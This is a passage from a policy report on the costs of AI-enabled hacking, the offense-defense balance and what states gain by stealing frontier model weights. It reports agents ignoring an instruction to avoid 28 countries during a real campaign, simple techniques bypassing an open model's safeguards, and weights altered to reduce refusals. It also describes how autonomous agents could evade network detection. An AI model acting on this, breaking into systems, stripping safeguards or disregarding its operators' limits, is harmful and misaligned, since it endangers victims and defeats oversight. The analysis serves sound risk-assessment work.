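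The attacker may also lose his exploit. If defenders capture a zero-day and the vendor patches the flaw, the exploit no longer works against anyone who updates. Suppose every failed attempt loses the exploit and replacing it costs $206,700, the average cost of weaponisation in Google DeepMind's study. With p = 0.3 and attempts at $100, each successful intrusion would cost about $483,000. If a model could find and build a replacement for $1,000, the figure would fall to about $2,700.

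The two kinds of saving therefore reinforce each other. A model that finds flaws cheaply lowers both the fixed cost of an operation and the loss from detection, since a lost exploit is easier to replace. This favours reckless automated attacks, even against targets that notice them, but does little for a spy whose main fear is exposure.

Another weakness of the formula is that it treats every attempt as an independent draw with the same chance of success. But some failures recur because the target has no flaw that the model can find. An attacker who has failed ten times against one network should suspect that p there is nearly zero, and further attempts will only add to his losses.

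### What attempts have cost in tests

AISI and Irregular have published prices that can replace the hypothetical $100. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that runs on its self-contained challenges, limited to 50 million tokens each, cost about $10 on average and never as much as $60. Irregular's own runs, limited to 1,000 steps, cost from under $1 for easier challenges to nearly $100 for some of the hardest. In Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, most successes on common website flaws cost less than $10 each. According to *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), most of the additional spending on offensive challenges goes to the model's reasoning and the commands it runs, so these prices should fall as computing gets cheaper.

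Attacking a whole network costs more. The table lists AISI's July 2026 prices for The Last Ones, its 32-step range, and the prices from Zero Energy, its newest and hardest range.

| Range | Model | Cost of an attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | About $85 | No complete runs |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | About $46 (estimate) | Stalled part of the way |
| The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
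| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | $429 (median) | Solved in every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 (median) | Solved in every completed run |

DeepSeek never finished, so its $1.19 can't be converted into a cost per success. Cheap open models may still matter soon. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that the open model Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. If its attempts cost the same as GLM-5.2's, each success would cost about $460, compared with $2,000 for an expert working 20 hours on the same range at the hypothetical wage of $100 an hour.

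A much higher price, $12,500 per attempt, has circulated for Claude Mythos Preview on that range. According to Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, the writer Breunig got this figure by multiplying AISI's limit of 100 million tokens by $125 per million, Anthropic's price for text the model writes. Text the model reads costs $25 per million, and an agent on a long task probably reads far more than it writes, so $12,500 is an upper limit. At that price and three successes in ten, each success would cost about $41,700, some twenty times the human's $2,000. If an attempt instead cost five times as much as one with Opus 4.6, about the ratio of their list prices, it would cost $425, and a success about $1,400. So it is unclear whether Mythos Preview was cheaper than an expert in April 2026, even with nobody defending the network.

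The December 2026 results are much less ambiguous. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. The models had access to the network but no account on the systems they had to take over. The $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra would pay an expert charging $100 an hour for less than two hours. AISI has not said how long an expert would need, but it is very unlikely that anyone could break into its hardest range that fast.

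When p is close to 1, d has little effect because failures are rare. A model that always succeeded for $168 would be cheaper than an assisted hacker at $6,000, whatever a failure cost. The models did succeed every time on the Zero Energy network, but it had only automatic protection on its machines, with no security staff and no AI that responded to incidents, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and some of Windows' own protections, and a mistake in the range's router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

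Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped to review the range's design, cautioned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). The tests therefore provide good values for c, no values for d, and a value for p that applies only where nobody responds. If each attempt costs $168 and each failure loses $10,000, a model would need to succeed about 64 per cent of the time to match the assisted hacker. If each failure loses $100,000, it would need to succeed about 94 per cent of the time.

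#### Buying a higher success rate

An attacker can raise p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, by letting each attempt run longer. AISI found that the success rate rises by about the same amount each time the token budget doubles, so each further gain costs twice as much as the last. As the budget grows, the cost per success first falls, then rises once the extra tokens mostly go to runs that will fail anyway. AISI suggests that testers look for the budget at which this cost is lowest.

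The best token budget per attempt is larger for an attacker who fears detection. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30 per cent of the time with 50 million. If a short run costs $1, a long one costs $25 and failures cost nothing, short runs are cheaper, at $20 per success against $83. If each failure costs $100, short runs cost $1,920 per success and long runs about $317. Against a defended target, a few long attempts are therefore cheaper than many short ones, unless the longer runs are easier to notice.

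### Supervision, and the limit set by headcount

An attacker can also supervise the model without directing every step. Help Net Security reports that AISI thinks a person steering the agent could improve its results, although AISI did not measure by how much. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two hours of supervision per attempt doubled the success rate from 30 to 60 per cent. At $100 an hour, supervision would cost $200 per attempt, twice as much as the model. The table compares four ways of working and assumes that the skilled hacker never fails. The last column shows how many successes one person could achieve in a 2,000-hour working year.

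| Way of working | Cost per success if failures cost nothing | If a failure costs $5,000 | If a failure costs $10,000 | Successes a year per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled hacker without AI | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | 20 |
| Skilled hacker with AI help | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | 33 |
| Agent with two hours' supervision | $500 | $3,830 | $7,170 | 600 |
| Unattended model | $333 | $12,000 | $23,700 | Limited only by computing |

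On these figures, the unattended model is cheapest only when a failure costs the attacker less than about $100. The supervised agent is cheapest from there up to about $8,250, and the assisted hacker is cheapest above that. Unattended attacks therefore suit crime against many weak targets, where hardly anyone notices or responds to a failure. Expert assistance suits operations against a few valuable targets that the attacker must avoid alerting, and the supervised agent suits the wide range of cases in between. Both thresholds rise as the model's success rate rises.

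The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 fits the middle of that range. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with an earlier case in which an attacker with limited technical skill used a coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. People remained heavily involved in directing that operation. Even so, if the attacker worked 160 hours that month, he spent on average fewer than ten hours on each victim. The agent did much of the remaining work, including writing the ransom notes, which demanded up to $500,000.

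Cost per success also omits the difference that matters most for the scale of attacks. Suppose a group has $1 million for a year and failures cost nothing. Without AI it can pay for 100 intrusions, and with AI assistance for about 166. In both cases the money pays for about 10,000 hours of hackers' work, so the group must find, vet and keep five full-time hackers. If it wants ten times as many intrusions, it needs fifty. Skilled people willing to break the law are scarce, so their pay would probably rise as the group hired more of them.

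With an unattended model, the same $1 million pays for 10,000 attempts, about 3,000 of which succeed. If each attempt took 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy, the group could finish them all in a year by running about 18 copies at once. Ten times as many attempts would take about 180 copies and more money for computing, but no more staff.

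## Does either capability favour attackers over defenders?

Easier attacks help attackers only if defenders fail to keep up, and defenders can use the same models. AI that finds software flaws could eventually favour software owners, who can search their own code first, but many organisations install fixes too slowly to benefit. Autonomous campaigns are harder to counter because they can finish before staff respond and can hit many weakly defended organisations at once. Expert assistance probably changes the balance less. Figures for 2025 and 2026 show attackers exploiting more flaws while organisations take longer to fix them. Nobody has measured how much of this AI caused, and the figures don't separate assisted attacks from autonomous ones.

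### Cheaper attacks and successful attacks

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year against a group of companies and 5 per cent succeed, causing 50 breaches. If AI makes attempts so cheap that there are 10,000 a year, defenders would have to stop 99.5 per cent of them, up from 95 per cent, to keep breaches at 50. AI might help them do that, so cheaper attempts don't necessarily favour attackers.

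"Offense-defense balance" also has several meanings. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists some, including the damage attacks cause, what each side spends and how difficult each side's task is. AI can move these in different directions. The September 2026 campaign against more than 1,200 websites breached sites cheaply but caused little known damage. The paper concludes that an overall verdict is probably not very useful, since the aim is to help defenders whichever side is ahead. For decisions about weights, the main question is whether defenders could contain the harm from a stolen model, and the answer may differ between a large software company and a school.

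### Searching for flaws

A software owner can search the original code for flaws before releasing the program, while an attacker often has only the finished program. Once the owner repairs a flaw, the repair protects every user who installs it.

More searching doesn't always help the owner, though. Garfinkel and Dafoe argued in 2019 that further investment tends to help attackers when both sides have invested little, and defenders when both have invested a lot. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains that with little investment, the owner has probably not found the flaw that an attacker finds, but with enough investment, the owner may have found every flaw.

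Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the owner each find any given flaw with probability p, independently of each other. The attacker can use the flaws that he finds and the owner misses, which number 100 × p × (1 − p) on average. This number rises until p reaches 0.5, then falls.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Average number of flaws the attacker can use | Chance that he has at least one |
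|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

The number of usable flaws peaks when each side finds half of all flaws, then falls. But for an attacker who needs only one way in, the fall makes little difference until the owner finds nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe did not claim that every technology follows this pattern. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), they found wide variation across military cases, with missiles likely to favour the attacker.

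The table assumes that attackers' and defenders' discoveries are unrelated. Two copies of the same model would probably find many of the same flaws, so a software owner who searched first with the same model as the attacker would do better than the table suggests. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Withers (2025) asks whether stronger AI systems find every flaw that weaker ones find. Stronger human researchers do not, since weaker ones sometimes spot flaws they missed. If stronger AI systems do, a developer can protect important software by giving its owners early access to the best model. A thief who stole the weights at that point would have the same model as the owners, and the owners' head start would shrink or disappear.

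Withers also doubts that owners can afford to search everything. Traditional security tools cost almost nothing to run, so defenders could use them everywhere. The strongest AI models charge for every token, so owners have to pay to search all of their software, while an attacker can search only one part. In a hypothetical example where a thorough search of one component costs $1,000, a company with 5,000 components would need $5 million to search them all, while an attacker could search the ten most exposed for $10,000.

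This argument is weaker for common software, because its maker can search for flaws on behalf of everyone who uses it. A maker with 10,000 business customers would spend only $500 per customer in this example. The argument is stronger for an organisation's in-house software and network setup, since nobody else will check those for it. Cheaper models don't remove the problem, because attackers pay the lower prices too.

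In September 2025, Withers still thought AI tended to favour defenders slightly. He wrote more about how attackers might gain because a shift in their favour would do more harm to national security, but he did not claim stronger evidence for it.

### Installing the repairs

Attackers can study a software fix to find the flaw it repairs, and AI can help them do this faster. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) describes a serious flaw that an AI research agent found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure, and five more did so within seven days. The discovery helped customers who updated at once, but it put the others at greater risk.

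Attackers may not even need to see the repair to find a flaw. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, the security specialist Schneier (2026) relays a developer's account that his agents found a flaw before the repair was public, when he knew only roughly what the flaw was about. Open-source projects usually keep a flaw secret until they can release a repair, but this protects users much less if a rumour is enough to find the flaw.

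Something similar happened with two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that most websites use, which leaked in October 2026. Attackers were trying to exploit them on Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix came out, according to *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article in the newsletter of the investment firm a16z.

Most organisations take weeks to install security updates. In Verizon's annual study of breaches, the median time to install a fix completely was 43 days in 2025, SecurityWeek reports. The credit-rating company Moody's used different data and found a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to exploit and 107 days for other flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*.

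These delays limit how much attackers can gain from working even faster. An organisation that updates on day 43 is exposed for 13 days if attacks begin on day 30, and for 39 days if AI brings them forward to day 4. Bringing them forward again to day 1 adds only three days. An organisation that updated within a week would avoid most of this exposure.

Automatic updates could help, but a faulty one can stop an organisation's computers as effectively as an attack. Withers cites the security company CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024, which disrupted businesses around the world. Repair work is also increasing as more flaws are discovered. The typical organisation in Verizon's study had about 50 per cent more critical flaws to repair than a year earlier. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* argues that reports of flaws now exceed the capacity to repair them, and that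 the backlog has forced some reporting programmes to close.

### Running whole campaigns

Once attackers are inside a network, defenders can use software that detects unusual activity and isolates a machine or blocks an account. Withers expects AI to help defenders do this because it can watch a large network at all hours, and because defenders can share what they learn while attackers have to work in secret.

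GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours to take over AISI's hardest simulated network. Among the breaches that Mandiant investigated, the median time to detect the attackers was 14 days in 2025, down from 146 in 2015, according to SecurityWeek. An organisation that slow would notice such an attack far too late. The comparison makes defenders look slower than they are, because Mandiant's figures leave out attacks that automatic defences stopped at once. Defenders would still have to detect such a model within hours, which probably means letting software act without waiting for a person.

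*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds that the chance of a breach depends more on the relative speed of attack and detection than on the number of attacks. Suppose a network has ten layers of defence, and an attack has an even chance of getting through each layer before the defender catches it. One attack in 1,024 gets past all ten, so 1,000 attacks have a 62 per cent chance of producing at least one breach.

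If the defender becomes twice as fast, the attacker has a one in three chance of winning at each layer, and the chance of a breach from 1,000 attacks falls below 2 per cent. Attackers would need about 58 times as many attempts to offset this. If the attacker becomes twice as fast instead, about one attack in 58 succeeds, and the defender needs 17 layers to bring the rate back to about one in a thousand.

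An autonomous model could increase both the number and the speed of attacks, whereas assisted attacks still pause at some steps until a hacker acts. Autonomy therefore threatens defenders more in this calculation, and the speed of attacks matters more than their number. The calculation leaves out stealth, and a spy may move slowly to avoid detection. The paper also cautions that AI's effect on relative speed is hard to predict, because many methods of attack and defence are already fast.

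#### What full automation would add

Withers calls full automation perhaps the most destabilising development for the balance between attackers and defenders. Sophisticated attacks can take months of preparation and thousands of hours of work, so a state struggles to have one ready when it needs it. He says this helps explain why cyber attacks played only a modest part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. He expects the largest effect to come when AI can do the last and hardest steps, because people limit the speed of attacks until then. This implies that expert assistance will mostly bring gradual gains.

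Autonomy could also reduce the traffic that defenders use to detect attacks. Human attackers usually stay in contact with the machines they have hacked, and defenders can look for that traffic. After the SolarWinds espionage campaign, redirecting the attackers' communications helped defenders see how far the breach had spread and contain it. An agent that made its own decisions inside the network would need much less outside contact. But a leading model is probably too large to copy into a victim's network unnoticed, so the attacker would have to use a much smaller model there or send data to a large one outside, and sending that data would create suspicious traffic.

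Attackers can also tolerate unreliable AI better than defenders can. Defensive software that wrongly isolates a machine may interrupt the business it is meant to protect. By contrast, Ezra and Zhang, who relay GreyNoise's findings, write that in the PaperCut campaign of August 2026 one person used a few hundred AI agents to compromise 395 organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries. The agents ignored an instruction to avoid 28 countries, but the campaign continued.

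Defensive AI can become a target too. Withers warns that attackers could trick a system that isolates suspicious machines into locking out legitimate staff. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models a related idea mathematically, comparing how much an extra unit of AI investment achieves for the attacker and for the defender. In this model, the defender can start with the advantage, but the attacker's AI works partly by undermining the defender's AI, so it has more to undermine as the defender relies more on AI. The defender's advantage can therefore shrink as its own investment grows, whereas Garfinkel and Dafoe expected high investment to help defenders. This result depends on how strongly one side's AI can undermine the other's, which nobody appears to have measured in real networks.

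#### Who adapts first

Large technology companies and banks will probably adopt defensive AI before hospitals, schools and small utilities, some of which struggle to follow existing security advice. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence. Attackers could therefore have the advantage for several years even if defenders eventually gain more from AI. Strong defenders would still face some risk during that time, because they may rely on suppliers or on free software that a few volunteers maintain.

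Some limits on attackers don't depend on how fast defenders adapt. A mechanical valve that releases pressure in a chemical plant keeps working whatever a hacker does to the computers. Someone usually has to physically carry an attack into a network with no outside connection. An autonomous model does not remove these obstacles, so it may make data theft much easier without making physical destruction nearly as easy.

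### What the figures for 2025 and 2026 show

The table lists the most relevant figures on attack and repair. The figures for time to exploitation come from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The monthly numbers of exploited flaws come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), as reported in TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026). The counts of newly disclosed flaws with high severity scores come from the security company Rapid7.

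| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from a repair's release to exploitation (Google) | 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 | −7 days in 2025 |
| Exploited flaws a month (Google) | 10.5 in 2025 | 18 in January to August 2026 |
| Exploited zero-days a month (Google) | 8 in 2025 | 11 in January to August 2026 |
| New serious flaws with confirmed exploitation (Rapid7) | 71 in 2024 | 146 in 2025 |
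| Median time to install a repair completely (Verizon) | 32 days in 2024 | 43 days in 2025 |
| Share of known exploited flaws that organisations repaired (Verizon) | 38% in 2024 | 26% in 2025 |
| Median time before detection (Mandiant) | 11 days in 2024 | 14 days in 2025 |

A negative time to exploitation means that attackers, on average, used a flaw before its repair was available. AI cannot explain most of the fall since 2018, because 64 days of the 70-day fall had happened by 2024, when AI agents could do little hacking by themselves. The average also covers only exploited flaws, so it falls if zero-days make up a larger share of them, even if nobody works faster.

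Google's 2026 figures are more suggestive. Attackers exploited about seven more flaws a month than in 2025, roughly three of them zero-days and four already known. Zero-days rose by more than a third, though TechRadar calls the increase marginal. Google's researchers say it is "possible" that attackers find it easier to use AI on known flaws than to discover new ones, but they do not claim to have shown that AI caused the increase.

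The same data also offer defenders some reassurance. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, yet attackers had exploited only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck found in July that attackers had exploited about 1 per cent of the flaws discovered by AI. A VulnCheck researcher thought AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

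The 1 per cent is higher than Google's overall rate, but the two companies used different data. AI-discovered flaws may also interest attackers more. Half of the AI-discovered flaws that Google identified let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26 per cent of other flaws. Google thinks this is largely because research teams point their AI agents at sensitive software.

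Verizon found that 31 per cent of breaches began with exploited flaws, which overtook stolen passwords for the first time in the study's 19 years. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that the researchers blamed slow patching more than AI. The incidents date from November 2024 to October 2025 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026), so the study provides little evidence about models that could complete AISI's ranges. It also measures how breaches began, so a larger share from exploited flaws does not mean that attackers succeeded more often overall.

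#### Assisted or autonomous?

None of these figures separates attacks by AI-assisted experts from attacks by autonomous models. Investigators can record that someone exploited a flaw without knowing how many hours of skilled work the attack took. Official records of flaws have no standard label for those that AI discovered, and cloud companies often repair such flaws without requesting a record.

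The speed of an attack is also poor evidence of what AI agents can do. Ezra and Zhang write that the PaperCut campaign broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds, but an ordinary script could do that once somebody had written it. The preparation is better evidence. Starting from an empty workspace, the agents built a test laboratory, wrote the exploits and broke into their first real victim, all in under four hours. To compare assisted and autonomous attacks, researchers would need to know how many people worked on each campaign, for how long, and how many of its attempts failed.

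Moody's wrote in October 2026 that nobody had publicly documented an attack by criminals or states on the scale of the incidents during developers' own tests. GreyNoise's count of 395 victims makes that claim debatable, although the PaperCut attackers used known flaws against organisations that had not updated their software. Moody's thought high computing costs and restricted access to the strongest models were holding back large autonomous campaigns, but that these barriers were probably temporary. Stealing a model's weights would remove the access restriction for whoever held the copy.

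### Testing OpenAI's and Google's reasoning

OpenAI warns that a model which removes bottlenecks "may upset" the balance between attackers and defenders by automating existing attacks and increasing their volume. The 2026 campaigns support the claim about automation, since individuals used agents to attack hundreds of organisations. Whether greater volume leads to more breaches depends on the victims. More attempts to exploit a known flaw achieve little against a company that has fixed it, but many organisations take more than a month to do so. OpenAI's argument is therefore stronger for weakly defended targets than for hardened ones. Its rules for High models also include helping to improve defensive tools and policies, which makes sense if defenders can restore the balance.

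Google argues that security above SL2+ is "likely not warranted" for cyber ability because defenders and society could adapt after a theft. This argument can hold even if defenders aren't ahead now, as long as they adapt well enough that stricter security would do more harm by slowing innovation than it would prevent. The rise in flaws discovered by AI shows that some defenders are adapting, and detection has improved greatly since 2015.

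But defenders cannot respond to a theft they don't know about. A state that stole a model would have good reason to hide the theft and use the model only against selected targets. Defenders could prepare for such models in general, and publicly available AI gives them a reason to do so, but they would not know which abilities the state had or when it got them.

Google argues against costly security for models that could manipulate people's beliefs, partly because the harm would develop slowly. Automated hacking can cause harm much faster, so the same reasoning would favour stronger protection for cyber-capable models. Google does not explain in its framework why speed matters in one case and not the other.

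Defenders may also have worse access to AI than the thief, because they must work within restrictions that the thief can remove, as Hugging Face's staff found in July 2026. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme will help only those who apply and qualify, and small organisations may do neither.

Google's reasoning is more convincing for a model that assists experts than for one that runs campaigns itself. Human hackers still limit the speed and number of assisted attacks, which gives defenders time to learn from early cases. An autonomous model could attack many organisations before they had learned from the first attack. The main exception is a model that finds zero-days for experts, since defenders cannot patch a flaw that nobody has reported. A direct test of Google's claim would run the strongest models against a network defended by security staff and automated response, and compare their results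 with and without expert help.

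## What would a state gain by stealing each kind of model?

A state would probably gain most from a model that can hack well-defended targets alone, because the state could then run more operations than its experts have time for. A model that assists experts would also be useful, but a state can get much of that help through ordinary accounts or from open models, which anyone can download. The best open models have trailed the best closed ones by about four to seven months in hacking ability, so a stolen model's advantage is short-lived. A theft could still do lasting harm if the copy reached weaker groups or helped the state break into another developer's systems.

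### Who benefits and who can steal

A model that helps non-experts is most useful to the attackers least able to steal it. An amateur (OC1, the lowest of RAND's attacker grades) could learn a great deal from the model but would almost certainly fail to break into a large developer. A leading state service (OC4) might succeed, but its hackers already know what the model would teach an amateur.

Google relies on this mismatch when it sets security levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It accepts that a leak could be highly damaging, because defences against some of these weapons are hard to build, but it still sets the level no higher than SL2+.

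This conclusion follows partly from how Google wrote the threshold, which counts only help to groups with low or medium resources. It would not count the harm if a state used a stolen model to improve its own biological weapons. That reasoning does not support stopping at SL2+ in cyber, where Google concedes that states might want the models.

### What a state already has

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), uses gates and ladders to explain why the same model helps some actors more than others. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. A higher gate is harder to reach, but the harm behind it is not necessarily worse. The ladder is what the actor can use to reach the gate, such as expertise, money, equipment, staff and access. Every actor starts with some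 rungs, and AI can add others.

If the gate is a break-in at a defended company, a novice lacks nearly every rung but a leading state service has them all, so a model adds little to whether the service can break in. But CSIS also counts a capability as significantly dangerous if it greatly increases the speed, scale, reliability or concealment of the harm, and a state can gain in all of these ways. The ladder does not measure scale well, because it shows whether an actor can reach a gate but not how many gates it can reach in a year.

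A state can gain more from expert assistance if it already employs experts. On nuclear weapons, CSIS cites Allison and Herzog, who argue that AI could help states that already have scientists, industry or civilian nuclear plants, while an ordinary person would still have no enriched uranium. Expert assistance in hacking is likewise useful only to people who can direct it. If a model made skilled hackers 1.4 times as fast, a state service with 1,000 of them would gain the equivalent of 400 more, and a syndicate with ten would gain the equivalent of four.

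Even a large service has more possible targets than people to attack them. It presumably attacks the most valuable ones first, so extra operations would go to lesser targets such as small suppliers, local governments and individual exiles. An autonomous model would make many of these worth attacking. Each might be worth little, but a state preparing for a crisis may want access to thousands of systems at once, and Sulmeyer thinks states have struggled to get it mainly because they have too few experts.

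A model might also have skills that a state's own hackers lack. In AISI's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, the two Astra models had an objective but no further guidance. Help Net Security reports that the models devised new techniques and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on cryptography, network protocols and the inner workings of operating systems. Few people know all three fields well. But RAND describes the strongest state attackers (OC5) as having expertise years ahead of public knowledge, so AISI's result doesn't show that the models have skills those attackers lack. A state would probably gain more skill in its routine operations, because its best people can't work on all of them.

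A state might also steal a model to keep its hacking secret. A hacking service that uses a customer account sends its targets, methods and findings through a foreign company's servers, where the company can monitor them. The company could not do this if the state ran its own copy of the weights. In September 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had identified and disrupted a series of hacking operations over the previous six months, and that the people using Claude for them included suspected state-sponsored groups. The report covers only the operations Anthropic noticed, so it is unclear how many others it missed.

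### Gain and opportunity for each attacker

For each grade of attacker, the table shows what the attacker would gain from each kind of model and its chance of stealing one guarded at SL2+. The entries are rough judgements based on RAND's descriptions of the attackers and the evidence on each capability, because nobody has measured the gain for every grade.

| Attacker | Non-expert uplift | Expert assistance | Autonomous intrusion |
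|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur | Large gain, since he learns basic attacks. Could not steal it | Small gain, since he cannot judge the advice. Could not steal it | Very large gain, with break-ins far beyond his skill. Could not steal it |
| OC2, professional opportunist | Small gain. Theft unlikely | Moderate gain, from faster work. Theft unlikely | Large gain, from many more victims. Theft unlikely |
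| OC3, crime syndicate | Very small gain. Theft unlikely without an insider | Moderate gain, from filling gaps in the team's skills. Theft unlikely without an insider | Large gain, from more victims without more recruits. Theft unlikely without an insider |
| OC4, standard state operation | Almost no gain. Theft feasible | Moderate gain, from more operations with the same staff. Theft feasible | Large gain, from operations beyond the state's headcount. Theft feasible |
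| OC5, top-priority state operation | No gain. Theft likely to succeed | Moderate gain, mostly in speed. Theft likely to succeed | Large gain in numbers, smaller in skill. Theft likely to succeed |

A state has almost no reason to steal a model whose only dangerous ability is helping beginners. It has some reason to steal one that assists experts and a stronger reason to steal one that can hack on its own. Amateurs and criminals would also gain a lot from an autonomous model, but they would have to get it from somebody else, such as an employee with access to the weights. This is why SL2+ adds protection against insiders.

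The large gains for criminals in the last column rest partly on a commentator's forecast. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects that criminal and quasi-state groups running AI agents privately will be able to manage teams of them through a break-in with little attention. He argues that no single task holds most of these groups back, so a model that helps with many tasks could greatly change their work. AI agents have already let individuals attack hundreds of organisations, which gives the forecast some support.

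### Getting the same help from an account

A state gains from stealing a model to the extent that the model is more useful to it than the best alternative. Without theft, the state can rent a leading model and accept the developer's monitoring, or run a weaker open model in private. Stealing a leading model would let it use that model without being monitored.

An account with the developer is a better substitute for stolen weights when a state wants expert assistance than when it wants autonomous hacking. An expert can ask about a piece of code without explaining why, and the questions may look like those of a programmer or a defender. If a model runs a whole break-in through an account, the developer's records may contain every stage of it. In the 2025 espionage campaign, a group with probable state backing ran supervised agents through accounts, but Anthropic caught the group.

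People who use a model through an account also face its refusals and filters. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, but did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and benefits from the comparison. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers also altered GLM-5.3's weights so that it refused less but could still do most normal tasks. A thief could alter a stolen model's weights in the same way.

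Instead of stealing a model's weights, a state could try to copy its abilities by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, has accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to improve its own Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation would explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Moonshot would have had few examples to learn from.

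If The Decoder is right, theft gives a state something that distillation cannot, but the evidence is thin. Kratsios's accusation is unproven, and Moonshot may have spent little effort on hacking skills. Kimi K3 wrote no complete exploits on ExploitBench, but GLM-5.3, released the following month, wrote some for the same flaws, so open models can evidently acquire the skill somehow.

### How far behind open models are

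*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, June 2026) makes the strongest version of this objection. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had just warned that AI was accelerating cyber threats. Uren took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought AI's offensive abilities could be kept from malicious people. If they can't be, guarding the weights of closed models achieves much less.

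In July 2026 AISI estimated that two leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks and almost seven on simulated networks, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. In 2025 AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

V4-Pro's results on the simulated networks suggest that open models lag further behind closed ones at carrying out whole attacks. It did worse on them than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for hacking. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to improve their performance. It warned that its estimate of the lag could not predict whether open models would soon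 match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the closed models that had made unusually large gains that April.

Kimi K3 was released the same month, and CAISI (2026), NIST's AI testing centre, evaluated it jointly with AISI. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench, the American models used an average of 20 of the 41 flaws to run their own code, and Kimi K3 did so with none.

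GLM-5.3, released in August, came much closer. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, it wrote working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that chance could easily explain. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview about four months before GLM-5.3's release. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that NIST also put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer delay, based on an index from the research organisation Epoch AI. The newer estimates therefore fall within AISI's range.

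Results on longer attacks vary. The Straits Times reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, whereas GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. The testing company Vals found a smaller gap on two simulated company networks, where a DeepSeek model met 73 per cent of the objectives and a restricted version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol met 81 per cent, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. In the harder scenario, which required crossing from one company's network into another's, DeepSeek met 21 of 31 objectives and GPT-6 Sol met 27. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol.

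#### What is left to steal

CAISI concluded that Kimi K3, once it had network access, could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself. A state can run such a model in private today without committing a crime against an AI company, so it would gain much less by stealing a model to attack many weak targets.

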